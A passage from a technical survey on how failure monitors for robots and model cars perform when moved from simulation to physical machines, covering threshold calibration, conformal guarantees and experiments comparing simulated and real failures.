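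Strict thresholds are also more sensitive to the reality gap. In the Gaussian example, one false alarm per 100,000 frames requires a threshold of 4.265. The shift in case A multiplied the false alarm rate by 3.4 at the old threshold, but it multiplies the rate by about 8 at this one, from 1.8 false alarms an hour to 15. Case B raises the rate to about 150 an hour. Few frames lie this far out in the tail, and a small change in the mean or spread can multiply their number.

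AUROC is a poor indicator of this because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. In *RAPT*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) tested monitors for a humanoid robot in simulation and allowed false alarms in only 0.5% of failure-free episodes. An older type of monitor had an average AUROC of 0.77 but caught 38% of the faulty episodes under this limit. Their own monitor, RAPT, had an AUROC of 0.92 and caught 72%.

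RAPT learns what normal movement looks like from simulation, but what it detects on the real robot depends on the data used to set its thresholds. If the thresholds come from simulated data, RAPT flags the mismatch between simulation and reality as a deviation, which helps engineers find the causes of the mismatch. Using a short recording of the real robot working normally lets the thresholds account for constant offsets, so an alarm is more likely to mean something new has gone wrong.

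### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets a threshold with a guarantee about false alarms, without assuming a bell curve or any other distribution of scores. The tester collects n failure-free scores, ranks them from lowest to highest, and chooses a target false alarm rate α. The threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 scores and a target of 5%, it is the 95th score.

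The guarantee comes from counting the places where a new failure-free score could fall among the 99 old ones. It could fall below them all, between two neighbours, or above them all, which makes 100 places. If each place is equally likely, the new score has a 5% chance of landing in one of the five above the threshold. The 90% rule described earlier for a robot policy, which used the highest score from each calibration run, works in much the same way.

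A new score is equally likely to take any place among the old ones only if the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. Independent draws from one fixed source meet this condition. Successive frames of one drive do not, because each closely resembles the one before. Using one score per run avoids this problem, but a target of one false alarm in 100,000 needs at least 99,999 calibration scores. A robot running at 50 frames a second produces that many frames in 33 minutes, but recording that many separate runs of a humanoid is impractical. Munn and colleagues say they used a simpler rule in RAPT because they needed very few false alarms, normal data contains rare spikes, and there are many separate signals. For each signal, they take the highest deviation in the calibration data and add a margin of five standard deviations.

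Even a perfect guarantee would cover only false alarms, not misses, because none of the calibration scores come from failures. It would also apply only to the average over all cases, so a monitor with a guaranteed false-alarm rate of 5% might raise false alarms in half of all drives in heavy rain and almost none in dry weather.

### How much of the guarantee survives a shift

Scores from a simulator and scores from a real machine come from different sources, so they are not exchangeable. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) defines the resulting loss as the coverage gap and bounds it using total variation distance. This distance, d, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. "A failure-free score exceeds the threshold" is one such event, so

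real false alarm rate ≤ α + d.

If a tester somehow knew that d was at most 0.5%, meeting a false-alarm target of 0.5% in simulation would guarantee a rate of at most 1% in reality. If d could be 1% or more, this bound would leave no room for false alarms in simulation, and the tester could not use it to guarantee a 1% rate.

For case A, d is 0.197, so a target of 1% guarantees only that the real rate is below 20.7%. The actual rate was 3.4%. The bound is correct but very loose, because d is measured on the event whose probability differs most between simulation and reality, which here is a score above 0.25. The bound would be exact only for a monitor that raised an alarm in 40% of failure-free simulated cases. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the bound for this reliance on the worst case, which prevents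 it from showing how the gap changes at a particular α.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that estimating d is impractical without knowing both probability distributions. A tester can generate as many simulated scores as needed but usually has few real ones, and those few are least likely to include the rare high scores that determine the false alarm rate.

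Both papers develop other measures of the shift. Xu and colleagues use Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. On six datasets, their training method reduced coverage gaps to 3.2%. That may be acceptable for a prediction that should be right 90% of the time, but it is three times the maximum false alarm rate of a monitor limited to 1%.

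Another option is to keep adjusting the monitor during operation. Lin and Lee describe a monitor that predicts a vehicle's path, estimates how close it will come to breaking a safety rule, and puts a margin of error around the estimate. Adaptive conformal prediction widens the margin when recent predictions have been poor and narrows it when they have been good. Its guarantee holds under any distribution shift, but only on average over the long run, so it doesn't rule out missing a failure in the first minute. The method also requires data on how its predictions turned out. In Lin and Lee's tests on simulated vehicles, the monitor caught most violations early, even under distribution shift.

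### A threshold carried from one simulator to another

Switching simulators is an easy way to test how well a monitor's threshold works when conditions change. Yu and Liu (2026), in *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation*, did this with a monitor that decides when a robot needs to retrain its movements. The monitor compares two seconds of recent motion with two seconds of normal motion. They trained it in the Genesis simulator on pairs of recordings in which the robot's physical properties, such as mass and friction, either stayed the same or changed. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores for 2,000 normal pairs from Genesis, for a false alarm rate of 1%.

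They then used another simulator, MuJoCo, as a stand-in for the real world. MuJoCo calculates contact and motion differently, and the researchers added sensor noise. Five robots, including a humanoid, a quadcopter and a small wheeled vehicle, moved through flat and rough environments. For each robot in each environment, the researchers tested 10,000 normal and 10,000 abnormal windows of motion. The table shows the results for Yu and Liu's monitor and for two versions that process the motion data differently.

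| Monitor | False alarms, flat | False alarms, rough | Misses, flat | Misses, rough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and Liu's network | 1% | 7% | 3% | 20% |
| Simpler neural network | 1% | 1% | 15% | 35% |
| Random Fourier features | 1% | 1% | 30% | 49% |

The threshold transferred well in the flat environment. In the rough one, the best detector raised seven times as many false alarms as intended, far more than chance variation in 2,000 calibration pairs could explain. The simpler network kept to its 1% target but missed 35% of the abnormal windows, so a tester who checked only its false alarms would have been wrongly reassured. The best detector missed fewer, but part of that lead may come from its extra false alarms. A fair comparison would raise its threshold until its false-alarm rate was also 1%.

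These figures do not isolate the effect of changing simulators. That would require the miss rates in Genesis for the same robots and terrain. Yu and Liu attribute the remaining misses in the rough environment to variation in the terrain.

The monitor looks much better when its results are counted by episode instead of by window. It flagged between 96% and 100% of abnormal episodes, depending on the robot and the environment, because a long episode gives it many chances to detect a problem. Long episodes also make at least one false alarm more likely. If an episode contained ten independent windows, a 7% false alarm rate per window would produce at least one false alarm in 52% of normal episodes. On this robot, each false alarm triggers an unnecessary round of retraining, which Yu and Liu warn can make its movements worse.

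## Do simulated failures recur on physical vehicles?

Testers can measure a monitor's miss rate in simulation only on failures that occur there. If the real vehicle fails in other situations, the monitor may catch every simulated failure and still miss many real ones. Several groups have looked for such differences by running matching tests in a simulator and on a physical machine. None of them scored a monitor's alarms, but their results show how many real failures a simulator can fail to reproduce.

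### A model car and its digital twin

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared the Donkey Car, a 1:16 scale electric car, with its digital twin, a simulated copy of that vehicle. The real car drove at up to 5 km/h around an indoor track 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide. The researchers rebuilt the track in the simulator from a photograph and matched the simulated camera to the real one. Three steering networks of different designs each drove 50 laps on both the real and simulated tracks without leaving the road.

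The researchers then altered the camera images as the car drove. They tested each of the three designs with 19 corruptions, such as blur, fog and changes in brightness, at five strengths, for a total of 285 configurations. Another 36 configurations used adversarial images, in which a computed pattern added to each frame pushes the steering to one side. Each configuration ran for one lap in each world, for 642 laps in all. The severity score was zero for a clean lap, low if the car left the road and recovered, and high if it left for good. Earlier failures scored higher.

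Under corruption, the severity scores were identical in 165 of the 285 configurations (58%). The real car did worse in 76 and the simulated car in 44. How well the severe failures (leaving the road for good) matched depended heavily on the type of corruption:

| Corruption | Laps in each world | Severe failures, simulation | Severe failures, real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 39 | 41 |
| Blur | 75 | 36 | 57 |
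| Weather | 60 | 50 | 49 |
| Brightness, contrast, saturation | 45 | 21 | 36 |
| Reduced resolution | 45 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 285 | 152 | 191 |

The simulator produced about the right number of severe failures from noise and weather, but far too few from blur and lighting. A tester who used it to choose failures for testing a monitor would give too little weight to blur and lighting.

Under adversarial images, failures were equally severe in simulation and on the physical vehicle in 20 of the 36 configurations, and more severe in simulation in the other 16. Stocco and colleagues suggest that the noise and variety of real images weaken the attack, and conclude that testers can study such attacks in simulation alone. The evidence for that conclusion is thin because it comes from one kind of attack on three network designs. Even if the 36 results were independent, failures could still be more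 severe on the physical vehicle in up to about 8% of such configurations.

Some of the disagreement may not come from the simulator. Each configuration had only one lap per world, and two laps in the same world might also have ended differently. The researchers also trained a separate copy of each network for each world, using 30 laps of human driving there, so the comparison also includes differences between the two copies. Training two copies on laps from the same world would have shown how much they disagree when the world doesn't change.

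### Matching steering, different uncertainty

On undisturbed laps, the distributions of steering angles in simulation and in the real world were statistically indistinguishable, but those of the car's path differed. The real car made sharper and more frequent corrections, which the researchers attribute to noisier images and to the delay between a command and the car's response. Measurement error could also explain part of the difference. The simulator records the car's exact position, while another neural network estimated the real car's position from the camera images, with an average error of 2.3 centimetres.

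The networks were also more uncertain on the real car, by a negligible amount for one design, a small amount for another and a large amount for the third. The researchers measured uncertainty by running each image through the network many times with random parts switched off and taking the variance of the steering angles. Checking the steering angles alone would not have revealed this difference. Many monitors use this kind of signal, so the result is a measured example of the shift in scores described earlier.

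### Using simulated uncertainty to choose physical tests

The level of uncertainty in simulation did not carry over to the real car, but it still helped predict which configurations would go wrong there after a clean simulated lap. Stocco and colleagues examined 86 configurations that the simulated car had completed without leaving the road. The real car failed in 25 of them, and 21 of those failures were severe. The researchers asked what would have happened if the real car had run only the configurations with above-median uncertainty in simulation.

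This rule would have skipped 44 of the 86 physical runs, or 51%. The remaining 42 runs included 21 of the 25 failures. Skipping 44 runs at random would have missed about 13 failures on average, so the uncertainty signal was informative. However, the four failures the rule missed were all severe, and they made up 19% of the 21 severe failures. The paper gives the loss as 5%, which is four out of all 86 runs. It also estimates that the rule would have saved nearly 13 hours, which is hard to reconcile with its figure of five minutes per test. At that rate, skipping 44 tests would save less than four hours.

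Simulated false alarm rates can make a monitor look too sensitive, because the simulator misses some failures that occur on the real car. Suppose a monitor had raised an alarm in each of the 42 clean simulated laps with high uncertainty. All 42 alarms would count as false in simulation, yet the real car failed in half of those configurations.

### Separating the images from the motion

*Mind the Gap!* measured the disagreement but could not separate its causes. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) separated them by adding two kinds of test between simulation and real driving. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car moves across the floor but receives simulated sensor data for its current position. In mixed-reality testing, the car uses its own sensors, and software inserts simulated objects into their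 data.

The researchers again used a Donkey Car, this time with a depth sensor as well as a camera, and tested two driving systems. One was a neural network, trained only on real images, that steered directly from camera images. The same network drove the car in every kind of test, which avoids the problem of separate copies. The other system grouped points from the depth sensor into obstacles and planned a path around them.

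On an easy course, neither system failed in any kind of test. On a harder course with an obstacle on a bend and another just after it, and in a room that the camera network had not seen in training, the numbers of failed runs were:

| System and course | Pure simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, hard course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
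| Camera network, new room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Depth-sensor system, hard course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Depth-sensor system, new room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

On the hard course, the simulator produced failures for the camera network that did not recur on the physical vehicle, and it missed real failures of the depth-sensor system. Stocco's lecture slides, *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), give this as a general rule that systems that steer directly from images perform worse in simulation than in reality, while systems built from separate modules perform better. The new room was an exception, since the camera network passed every simulated run there and failed every real one. Engineers therefore can't correct simulated results by assuming that the simulator always understates the performance of one type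 of system.

Perception mattered more than motion in these tests. In the pure simulator, the car travelled 30% too far at a fixed throttle, and the radius of its left turns was 45% too small. Using a real car removed almost all of these errors, but the camera network still failed all five runs on the hard course. It stopped failing only when it received mostly real images. For the depth-sensor system, the researchers bypassed perception by giving the planner the true positions of the obstacles. Failures in the real runs fell from four in eight to none, and the average distance between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25.

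The samples are small. Four failures in eight runs give a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 84% for the true failure rate. Lambertenghi and colleagues also warn that their simulator's images were not fully realistic, which may have exaggerated the effect of perception. At higher speeds, errors in braking and grip could matter more.

The depth-sensor system on the hard course is the most worrying case for testing a monitor. The real car failed half the time, but pure simulation produced no failures, so a tester relying on it could not have measured the monitor's miss rate. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that many current monitors have been tested only in simulators, and propose mixed reality for staging crashes with real sensor noise and delays. The obstacle exists only in the sensor data, so the car can hit it without damage.

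### Failures that looked harmless in simulation

Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, asked whether failures found by an automated search recur on a real robot. Their robot, a small four-wheeled LeoRover, uses a neural network to follow a track of coloured tape from camera images. The search placed up to ten small circles of noise on the camera image to change the steering as much as possible while altering few pixels. It favoured the parts of the image that most influenced the network.

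The search produced 600 patterns. The researchers ran each one twice in the Gazebo simulator and then chose 60 for the real robot, 30 that had driven the simulated robot off the track and 30 that had not. Each of the 60 had one physical run. Comparing both simulator runs with the physical result gave 120 comparisons:

| | Real robot left the track | Real robot stayed on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot left the track | 58 | 3 |
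| Simulated robot stayed on | 28 | 31 |

When the simulated robot failed, the real one also failed 95% of the time. But the simulator reproduced only 58 of the 86 real failures (67%). The other 28 looked harmless in simulation. Each pattern counts twice, so these 28 failures come from at least 14 but fewer than 28 different patterns.

The 67% figure depends on the researchers' choice of equal numbers of failing and harmless patterns. In the typical search, about 70% of the patterns made the simulated robot fail. If the 600 patterns had that mix, and the real robot failed at the same rates within each group, the simulator would have found about 82% of the real failures. The researchers' choice does not affect the share of harmless simulated runs that failed in reality, which was 28 of 59, or 47%.

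Part of the disagreement may come from the set-up. The simulated track was a large oval, while the real one was U-shaped, with tighter turns and less room to recover. Failure was also defined differently: the simulated robot failed when its centre strayed too far from the middle of the road, and the real robot failed when both front wheels had crossed the line and the camera could no longer see the line. Stocco and colleagues matched their simulated and real tracks more closely, and about 88% of their real failures under corruption also occurred in simulation, although not always with the same severity.

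Patterns that made the simulated robot fail sooner also tended to make the real one fail sooner, with a correlation of 0.62, but the real robot generally failed earlier. Sohail and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to the shape of the track. An earlier failure leaves less time for a warning, so a monitor that warns early enough in simulation may warn too late on the real robot.

### What the missing failures do to a miss rate

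Suppose that a share r of real failures also occurs in the simulator. The monitor misses a share m of these and a share u of the failures that the simulator never produces. Its real miss rate is then

rm + (1 − r)u.

A simulated test can at best estimate m, the monitor's miss rate on real failures that the simulator reproduces. It gives no information about u, the miss rate on the rest. If m is 10% and r, the share of real failures that the simulator reproduces, is 67%, the real miss rate could be from about 7%, if the monitor catches every unseen failure, to 40%, if it catches none. With r at 88%, the range is 9% to 21%. The upper end deserves attention, particularly for learned failure predictors trained on simulator data. The range also assumes that the monitor detects recurring failures equally well in simulation and on the vehicle, which can be false if its scores shift between the two.

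Simulated failures are still useful evidence when they recur on the physical machine, because a tester can then check there whether the monitor gives its alarm in time. A simulation without failures supports a much weaker conclusion. In the two experiments with image corruptions and noise patterns, 29% and 47% of the runs without failures in simulation failed on the real machine. Those shares are high partly because the researchers chose conditions meant to cause failures. Ordinary driving would give lower shares, but people testing a monitor are interested in the conditions meant to cause failures.

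### When simulators disagree

Running the same test in a second simulator is cheaper than building a track, and it can reveal results that depend on the choice of simulator. *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier comparison by Borg and colleagues, who tested a pedestrian detector in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. The simulators often gave different results about whether the system had behaved safely, so a company's conclusion could have depended on which one it used.

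Biagiola and colleagues tried to make use of such disagreements. They tested three designs of lane-keeping network in two simulators, Udacity and BeamNG, which calculate the motion of a car differently. They called the pair "digital siblings". A search generated roads in each simulator, and the researchers then ran every road in the other one too. They grouped the roads by number of turns and sharpness of the bends, and for each group multiplied the two failure rates:

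combined failure rate = rate in simulator A × rate in simulator B.

On one group of roads with three turns, the car failed in the Udacity simulator but never in BeamNG. The combined failure rate was zero, and the car did not fail on these roads in the reference test. On a group of roads with one sharp turn, the car always failed in both simulators and failed half the time in the reference test.

The researchers trained each design both on plain simulator images and on images altered to look real, which made six cases. In four of them, the combined failure rate correlated better with the reference than either simulator's rate did. Its correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.71, so even the combined rate left much unexplained. In one case it correlated less well than either simulator's rate. Combining the simulators more dependably protected against choosing the worse one, which a tester can't identify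 without real data.

The reference was a third simulator, the Donkey Car's digital twin. Biagiola and colleagues justify it with a finding from *Mind the Gap!* that steering angles on the real car and its twin are statistically indistinguishable. The paper also found that the paths and many of the failures differ. The experiment therefore shows that two general simulators can predict the results of a more specialized one, but not that they can predict real failures.

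Multiplying the two simulators' failure rates is also a poor rule for testing a monitor. If the car fails in 80% of runs in one simulator and 10% in the other, the product is 8%. This filters out spurious failures but hides a real danger that only one simulator reproduces. A tester worried about false confidence should keep every failure that occurs in either simulator and try the ones on which the simulators disagree on the physical car. That takes more physical runs, some wasted on spurious failures.

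### From a model car to a street

These physical tests used small, slow vehicles on marked tracks, without traffic. A model car doesn't reproduce the weight or suspension of a full-size one, and an indoor track has no low sun or wet asphalt. Speed matters particularly for monitors because, with equally hard braking, a car at 50 km/h takes ten times as long to stop as one at 5 km/h. An alarm that comes in time for the model could therefore come too late on a road. The shares of failures that recurred, such as 67% and 88%, apply only to the vehicles and tracks tested and aren't valid correction factors for a full-size car.

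In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) altered the live sensor data of a full-size car, a Volkswagen Passat, as it drove at 20 km/h along a public street with parked cars and no lane markings. Without using a simulator, they compared the car's failures with the effect of the same alterations on recorded data, a cheaper test in which the system's decisions never move the car.

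Errors on recordings were a weak predictor of failures on the street. For a network that steered from camera images, the correlation between its steering error on recordings and its failure rate on the street was 0.56. None of the five combinations of alteration and strength that did the most harm on recordings were among the five worst on the street. One filter barely changed the average steering error but caused a collision near the end of the route, while simulated raindrops caused a much larger error and no failures. For a second system, which used laser scanners, the corresponding correlation was 0.40. Lambertenghi and colleagues observed that this system briefly lost vehicles and then detected them again, which may have been enough to cause collisions even though average detection remained good.

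The artificial alterations resembled real conditions closely enough for training on them to help. The original camera network failed in 11 of 12 runs with a wet road, mud on the windscreen, raindrops or sun glare. After further training on altered images, it completed all 12. Both versions had trained on the same street, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

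## Monitors built in simulation and tested on real robots

The experiments on recurring failures compared how vehicles behaved, but a few groups have evaluated monitors directly by counting their misses and false alarms both in simulation and on a physical robot. If the robot runs the monitor from simulation unchanged, with the same network and threshold, any rise in errors shows how much performance the monitor loses in transfer. If the researchers instead train a new monitor on recordings of the real robot, they test whether the method works in both settings but don't measure that loss.

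Suppose a monitor trained in simulation misses 10% of failures there. On the real robot, it misses 30% if used unchanged and 15% if retrained on real data. A paper that reports only the 10% and 15% figures is accurate, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the monitor would miss about 15% of failures on the robot without retraining, which is half the actual rate.

### An error bound for a drone and a robot arm

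In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) moved a monitor from simulation to a real drone unchanged. A neural network used depth images, which record the distance to each visible surface, to choose one of several fixed manoeuvres for flying past obstacles. The monitor was a second network that checked the four latest depth images 20 times a second. When it predicted a crash, the drone stopped and landed. Stopping took about half a second, so the alarm had to come at least ten images before the collision.

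The researchers trained the monitor in simulated obstacle fields and derived an upper limit on its error rate in new ones. An error here is a run with either a missed failure or a false alarm. The method, called PAC-Bayes, produces a probability distribution over networks instead of a single network. Let P₀ be the distribution before training on a set of N environments, and P the distribution afterwards. With probability at least 1 − δ,

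error in new environments ≤ error in the N environments + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N].

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training moved P from P₀. The square root is a penalty for overfitting, because if a network changes a lot to fit its N environments, its low error may come partly from peculiarities of those environments.

Farid and colleagues used 10,000 environments to obtain P₀ and another 10,000 to compute the bound. If δ is 1%, the penalty is about 2 percentage points even when P equals P₀, and halving it takes roughly four times as many environments. Each run counts as one case, however many frames it contains, so the similarity between successive frames doesn't affect the bound.

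The bound assumes that new environments come from the same probability distribution as the training environments, which were simulated. It therefore guarantees nothing for a physical drone unless the simulator reproduces the distribution of real environments. Farid and colleagues leave the case where the distributions differ to future work.

Another weakness is that the bound adds misses and false alarms together. That is tolerable for a drone that crashes often, as this one did: it crashed in 25% of the ordinary simulated obstacle fields and in 51% of those with extra obstacles hidden behind the visible ones. If a drone crashed once in 1,000 flights, a monitor that never raised an alarm would have an error rate of 0.1%, far below any bound in the study. The researchers derived a second bound that weights the two errors separately, but its penalty depends on how many examples of the rarer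 outcome the training set contains. They acknowledge that a system with a 99.9% success rate might need a very large training set.

They also trained a monitor for a robot arm that had to lift one of three mugs off a tabletop. The table shows the bounds and measured errors for the drone and for two versions of the arm's policy.

| Test | Bound | Error in simulation | Error on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
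| Drone, ordinary obstacles | 12.8% | 10.1% | 6.7% (1 of 15) |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 15.4% | 12.5% | 13.3% (2 of 15) |
| Arm, more successful policy | 8.7% | 5.8% | 6.7% (2 of 30) |
| Arm, less successful policy | 13.0% | 10.1% | 13.3% (4 of 30) |

The error rate measured on the real robots stayed under the bound in three tests and slightly exceeded it in the fourth, but the samples are too small to provide strong evidence for or against the bound. At 95% confidence, the true error rate could be as high as 28% after one error in 15 runs, and 36% after two. For the arm, a true rate of exactly 13% would produce an average of 3.9 errors in 30 runs, so four errors are no evidence against the bound. Farid and colleagues mention chance and differences between simulated and real camera images as possible causes of the excess.

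The drone's monitor missed no real failures, but there were only two among the ordinary obstacles and nine among the hidden ones. At 95% confidence, its miss rate could still be as high as 78% for ordinary obstacles and 28% for hidden ones.

The drone test also left out much of the reality gap. A motion-capture system located the drone and the obstacles, and a computer generated the depth images from those positions, so neither network received an image from a real depth sensor. The simulated manoeuvres were recordings of the real drone's flight. This made the simulated and real tests match closely, but the drone results provide almost no evidence about perception.

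The arm is a better test because its images came from a real camera on its wrist. To prepare the monitor for real images, the researchers added noise to the simulated depth values and randomly changed the colours of 5% of the pixels. In the two arm tests shown, the monitor caught 10 of 11 real failures, on mugs that were not among the 50 simulated shapes. This is some evidence that the monitor transfers from simulation to a real robot, though the sample is small.

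### RAPT and its three minutes of real data

RAPT, the humanoid monitor described earlier, is an intermediate case because Munn and colleagues carried over its network to real robots but not its thresholds. The network reconstructs the robot's readings of its own body, and a poor reconstruction raises the anomaly score. In simulation, the researchers injected 15 kinds of anomaly while the robot walked, threw an object or performed one of two dances. With false alarms limited to 0.5% of normal episodes, RAPT detected 67% to 75% of the anomalous episodes, depending on the task.

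RAPT was then tested on a physical Unitree G1 humanoid. Together with a simple check for readings outside their normal range, it detected 56 of 63 anomalous runs (89%) and raised a false alarm in one of 15 normal runs. RAPT alone detected 54 of the anomalous runs.

Before these runs, the researchers reset the thresholds using three normal one-minute runs on the real robot. The 89% therefore does not show how the network, which was trained in simulation, would have performed with thresholds also set there. With those thresholds, it might well have raised many more false alarms, because it would also have reacted to the reality gap. Munn and colleagues used that sensitivity during setup, when RAPT flagged badly tuned control settings in the robot's wrists.

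The different mix of anomalies alone could account for the rise from about 72% to 89%, so the rise doesn't show that the monitor works better in reality. The physical anomalies included pushes, collisions, extra loads and motor failures, and nobody matched their severity to that of the simulated ones.

The false alarms are even harder to compare. One false alarm in 15 runs is 6.7%, more than ten times the 0.5% limit set in simulation, but a monitor with a true rate of 0.5% would produce at least one in 15 runs about 7% of the time. Showing at 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.5% would have taken 598 normal runs without a false alarm. Longer runs also give a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm, and this one came in a ten-minute run in which RAPT gave about 30,000 verdicts.

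RAPT's large lead over its rivals did carry over from simulation to the real robot. In simulation, three older monitors with the same range check detected between 34% and 38% of anomalous episodes, averaged over the tasks. On the recordings from the real robot, they detected only 16 to 18 of the 63 anomalous runs and raised false alarms in two to nine of the 15 normal ones. Differences in the anomalies are unlikely to explain such a large lead.

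### Why two refitted monitors did worse on real arms

Ahmed and colleagues refitted all of MIND, the monitor that reads a policy's internal features, for the physical robot. The arm ran its own fine-tuned copies of the π0.5 policy, so the researchers trained new feature dictionaries and alarms on recordings of real attempts. One task was to put a pot and its lid on a stove, and the other was to stack cups.

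The AUROC fell from 0.991 in simulation to 0.70 on the stove task and 0.60 on the cups. The best prespecified variants reached 0.84 and 0.70. With only 19 stove attempts and 22 cup attempts, the 95% intervals for the main monitor included 0.5, which is chance level.

Ahmed and colleagues found that the weaker results on the real robot came from how little of each failure the recordings contained, rather than from the small samples or the reality gap. A simulated arm can go on failing until the time limit, and in failed attempts by OpenVLA, a different simulated policy, 64% to 66% of the frames came after the failure began. On the real robot, an operator stopped the arm about two seconds after something went wrong, so only 9% to 14% of the frames did. When they cut the OpenVLA data down to the robot's numbers of successes and failures, MIND still reached a median AUROC between 0.86 and 1.00.

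This difference will affect most such comparisons, because operators will stop a real arm that is pushing against a stove, even if that leaves the data incomplete. A fall in AUROC therefore does not by itself measure the reality gap, since a monitor may have less to detect on the robot when the test ends sooner. On the stove task, the best variant still caught 8 of 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator intervened, with one false alarm in eight successful attempts.

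The monitor in *SAFE* (2025) also did worse on a real arm than in simulation, for a different reason. It is trained to predict failures from the last layer of a policy's network. *SAFE* trained it on successes and failures from several tasks and tested it on other tasks, with separate versions for simulation and the real arm. All runs of a task were scored at the same length, so a monitor that only tracked elapsed time would have had no advantage.

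On new tasks in simulation, the two designs of SAFE had AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.80 with a policy called π0-FAST. On new tasks with a real arm, no monitor in the comparison exceeded 0.64. *SAFE* attributes the lower scores to more varied failures on the real arm. In simulation, π0-FAST mostly failed when its movements became unstable and the arm swung out of the camera's view. The 13 real tasks ranged from closing a door to unfolding a cloth.

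Results from a simpler detector in the same comparison suggest that performance dropped less on familiar tasks. This detector measures how close the policy's internal state is to stored examples of success and failure. Its AUROC fell from 0.92 in simulation to 0.80 on the real arm for tasks included in training, and from 0.84 to 0.60 for new tasks. A simulated benchmark dominated by one kind of failure can therefore make generalization look easier than it is.

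Thresholds can also become unreliable when the task changes. SAFE set its thresholds by conformal calibration on successful runs of the training tasks. On new tasks, false alarms exceeded the intended rate in three of the five sets of tests, two in simulation and one on the real arm. The guarantee on false alarms therefore failed even without a move from simulation to reality.

### A detector that went from first to last

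*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) compared six detectors on simulated tasks and on six real robot-arm tasks. It used two policies, X-VLA and π0.5, and fitted the detectors separately in each setting. The experiment is useful mainly for its rankings, because someone who picks a monitor in simulation and then refits it for the real robot relies on how the candidates rank, not on their exact error rates.

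Both policies plan a short stretch of movement, carry out the first part and then plan again, so each plan overlaps with the one before. The STAC detector samples many plans at each step and compares the overlapping parts statistically. VLA-FAIL, the researchers' own detector, raises an alarm if either its consistency check or its novelty score crosses its threshold. The consistency check compares only the previous plan with the new one, relative to the arm's speed. The novelty score measures how unusual the activity in the policy's last layer is. Of the other two detectors, one measures the scatter of sampled actions and the other measures the policy's training error on its own plan.

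The table gives the average area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are for real failures, and the area averages precision over thresholds at which the monitor catches different shares of the failures. A perfect monitor scores 1.

| Detector | X-VLA, simulation | X-VLA, real arm | π0.5, simulation | π0.5, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
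| Consistency check | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Novelty score | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| VLA-FAIL | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Scatter of actions | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Training error | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Unlike AUROC, this measure depends on how common failures are, so the figures are safer to compare within a column than between simulation and reality. STAC's rank within the columns changed sharply from simulation to reality. For X-VLA, it was the best of the six detectors in simulation but the worst on five of the six real tasks. For π0.5, it came last in simulation and second on the real arm.

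The consistency check, by contrast, ranked first or second in every column. Seligmann and colleagues suggest that it works better when a policy has several good ways to do a task, because it uses only the plans the robot actually adopted. The simulated and real tasks differed, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of simulation. Still, an engineer could have seen from the simulations alone that STAC's result depended heavily on the policy. Good scores with both policies predicted the ranking on real robots better than the highest score with one policy.

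A good ranking also does not guarantee a usable threshold. The researchers set each threshold with 20 successful real runs, and one unusual run can push the threshold far too high. On a real block-stacking task with X-VLA, the novelty score had an area of 0.83 but caught only 7% of the failures at its calibrated threshold. VLA-FAIL caught 52%, with no false alarms.

Seligmann and colleagues also retrained RAPT for robot arms. Across four real tasks and both policies, its area ranged from 0.52 to 0.98. RAPT's method can therefore work on a different kind of robot, at least on some tasks, but none of these results came from the network trained on the simulated humanoid.

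### Surgical tasks with no overlap

Nearly equal results in simulation and reality can also be misleading. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor on four surgical robot tasks. The monitor learns from successful demonstrations how the camera image should change over the next four steps, given the robot's commands, and scores how far the actual image departs from this. Two tasks were simulated (picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post), and two used a physical robot (pulling back artificial tissue and inserting a small tube called a shunt). Each task had its own monitor and threshold, so no single monitor was tested in both settings.

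With a camera on the instrument's wrist, the monitors caught 230 of 240 simulated failures (96%) and 76 of 80 real ones (95%). With a fixed camera, they caught 85 of the 240 simulated failures (35%) and 63 of the 80 real ones (79%). The simulated and real tests shared no tasks or monitors, so the similar wrist-camera rates don't show that monitors transfer well to real robots, and the gap between the fixed-camera rates doesn't show that failures are much harder to catch in simulation.

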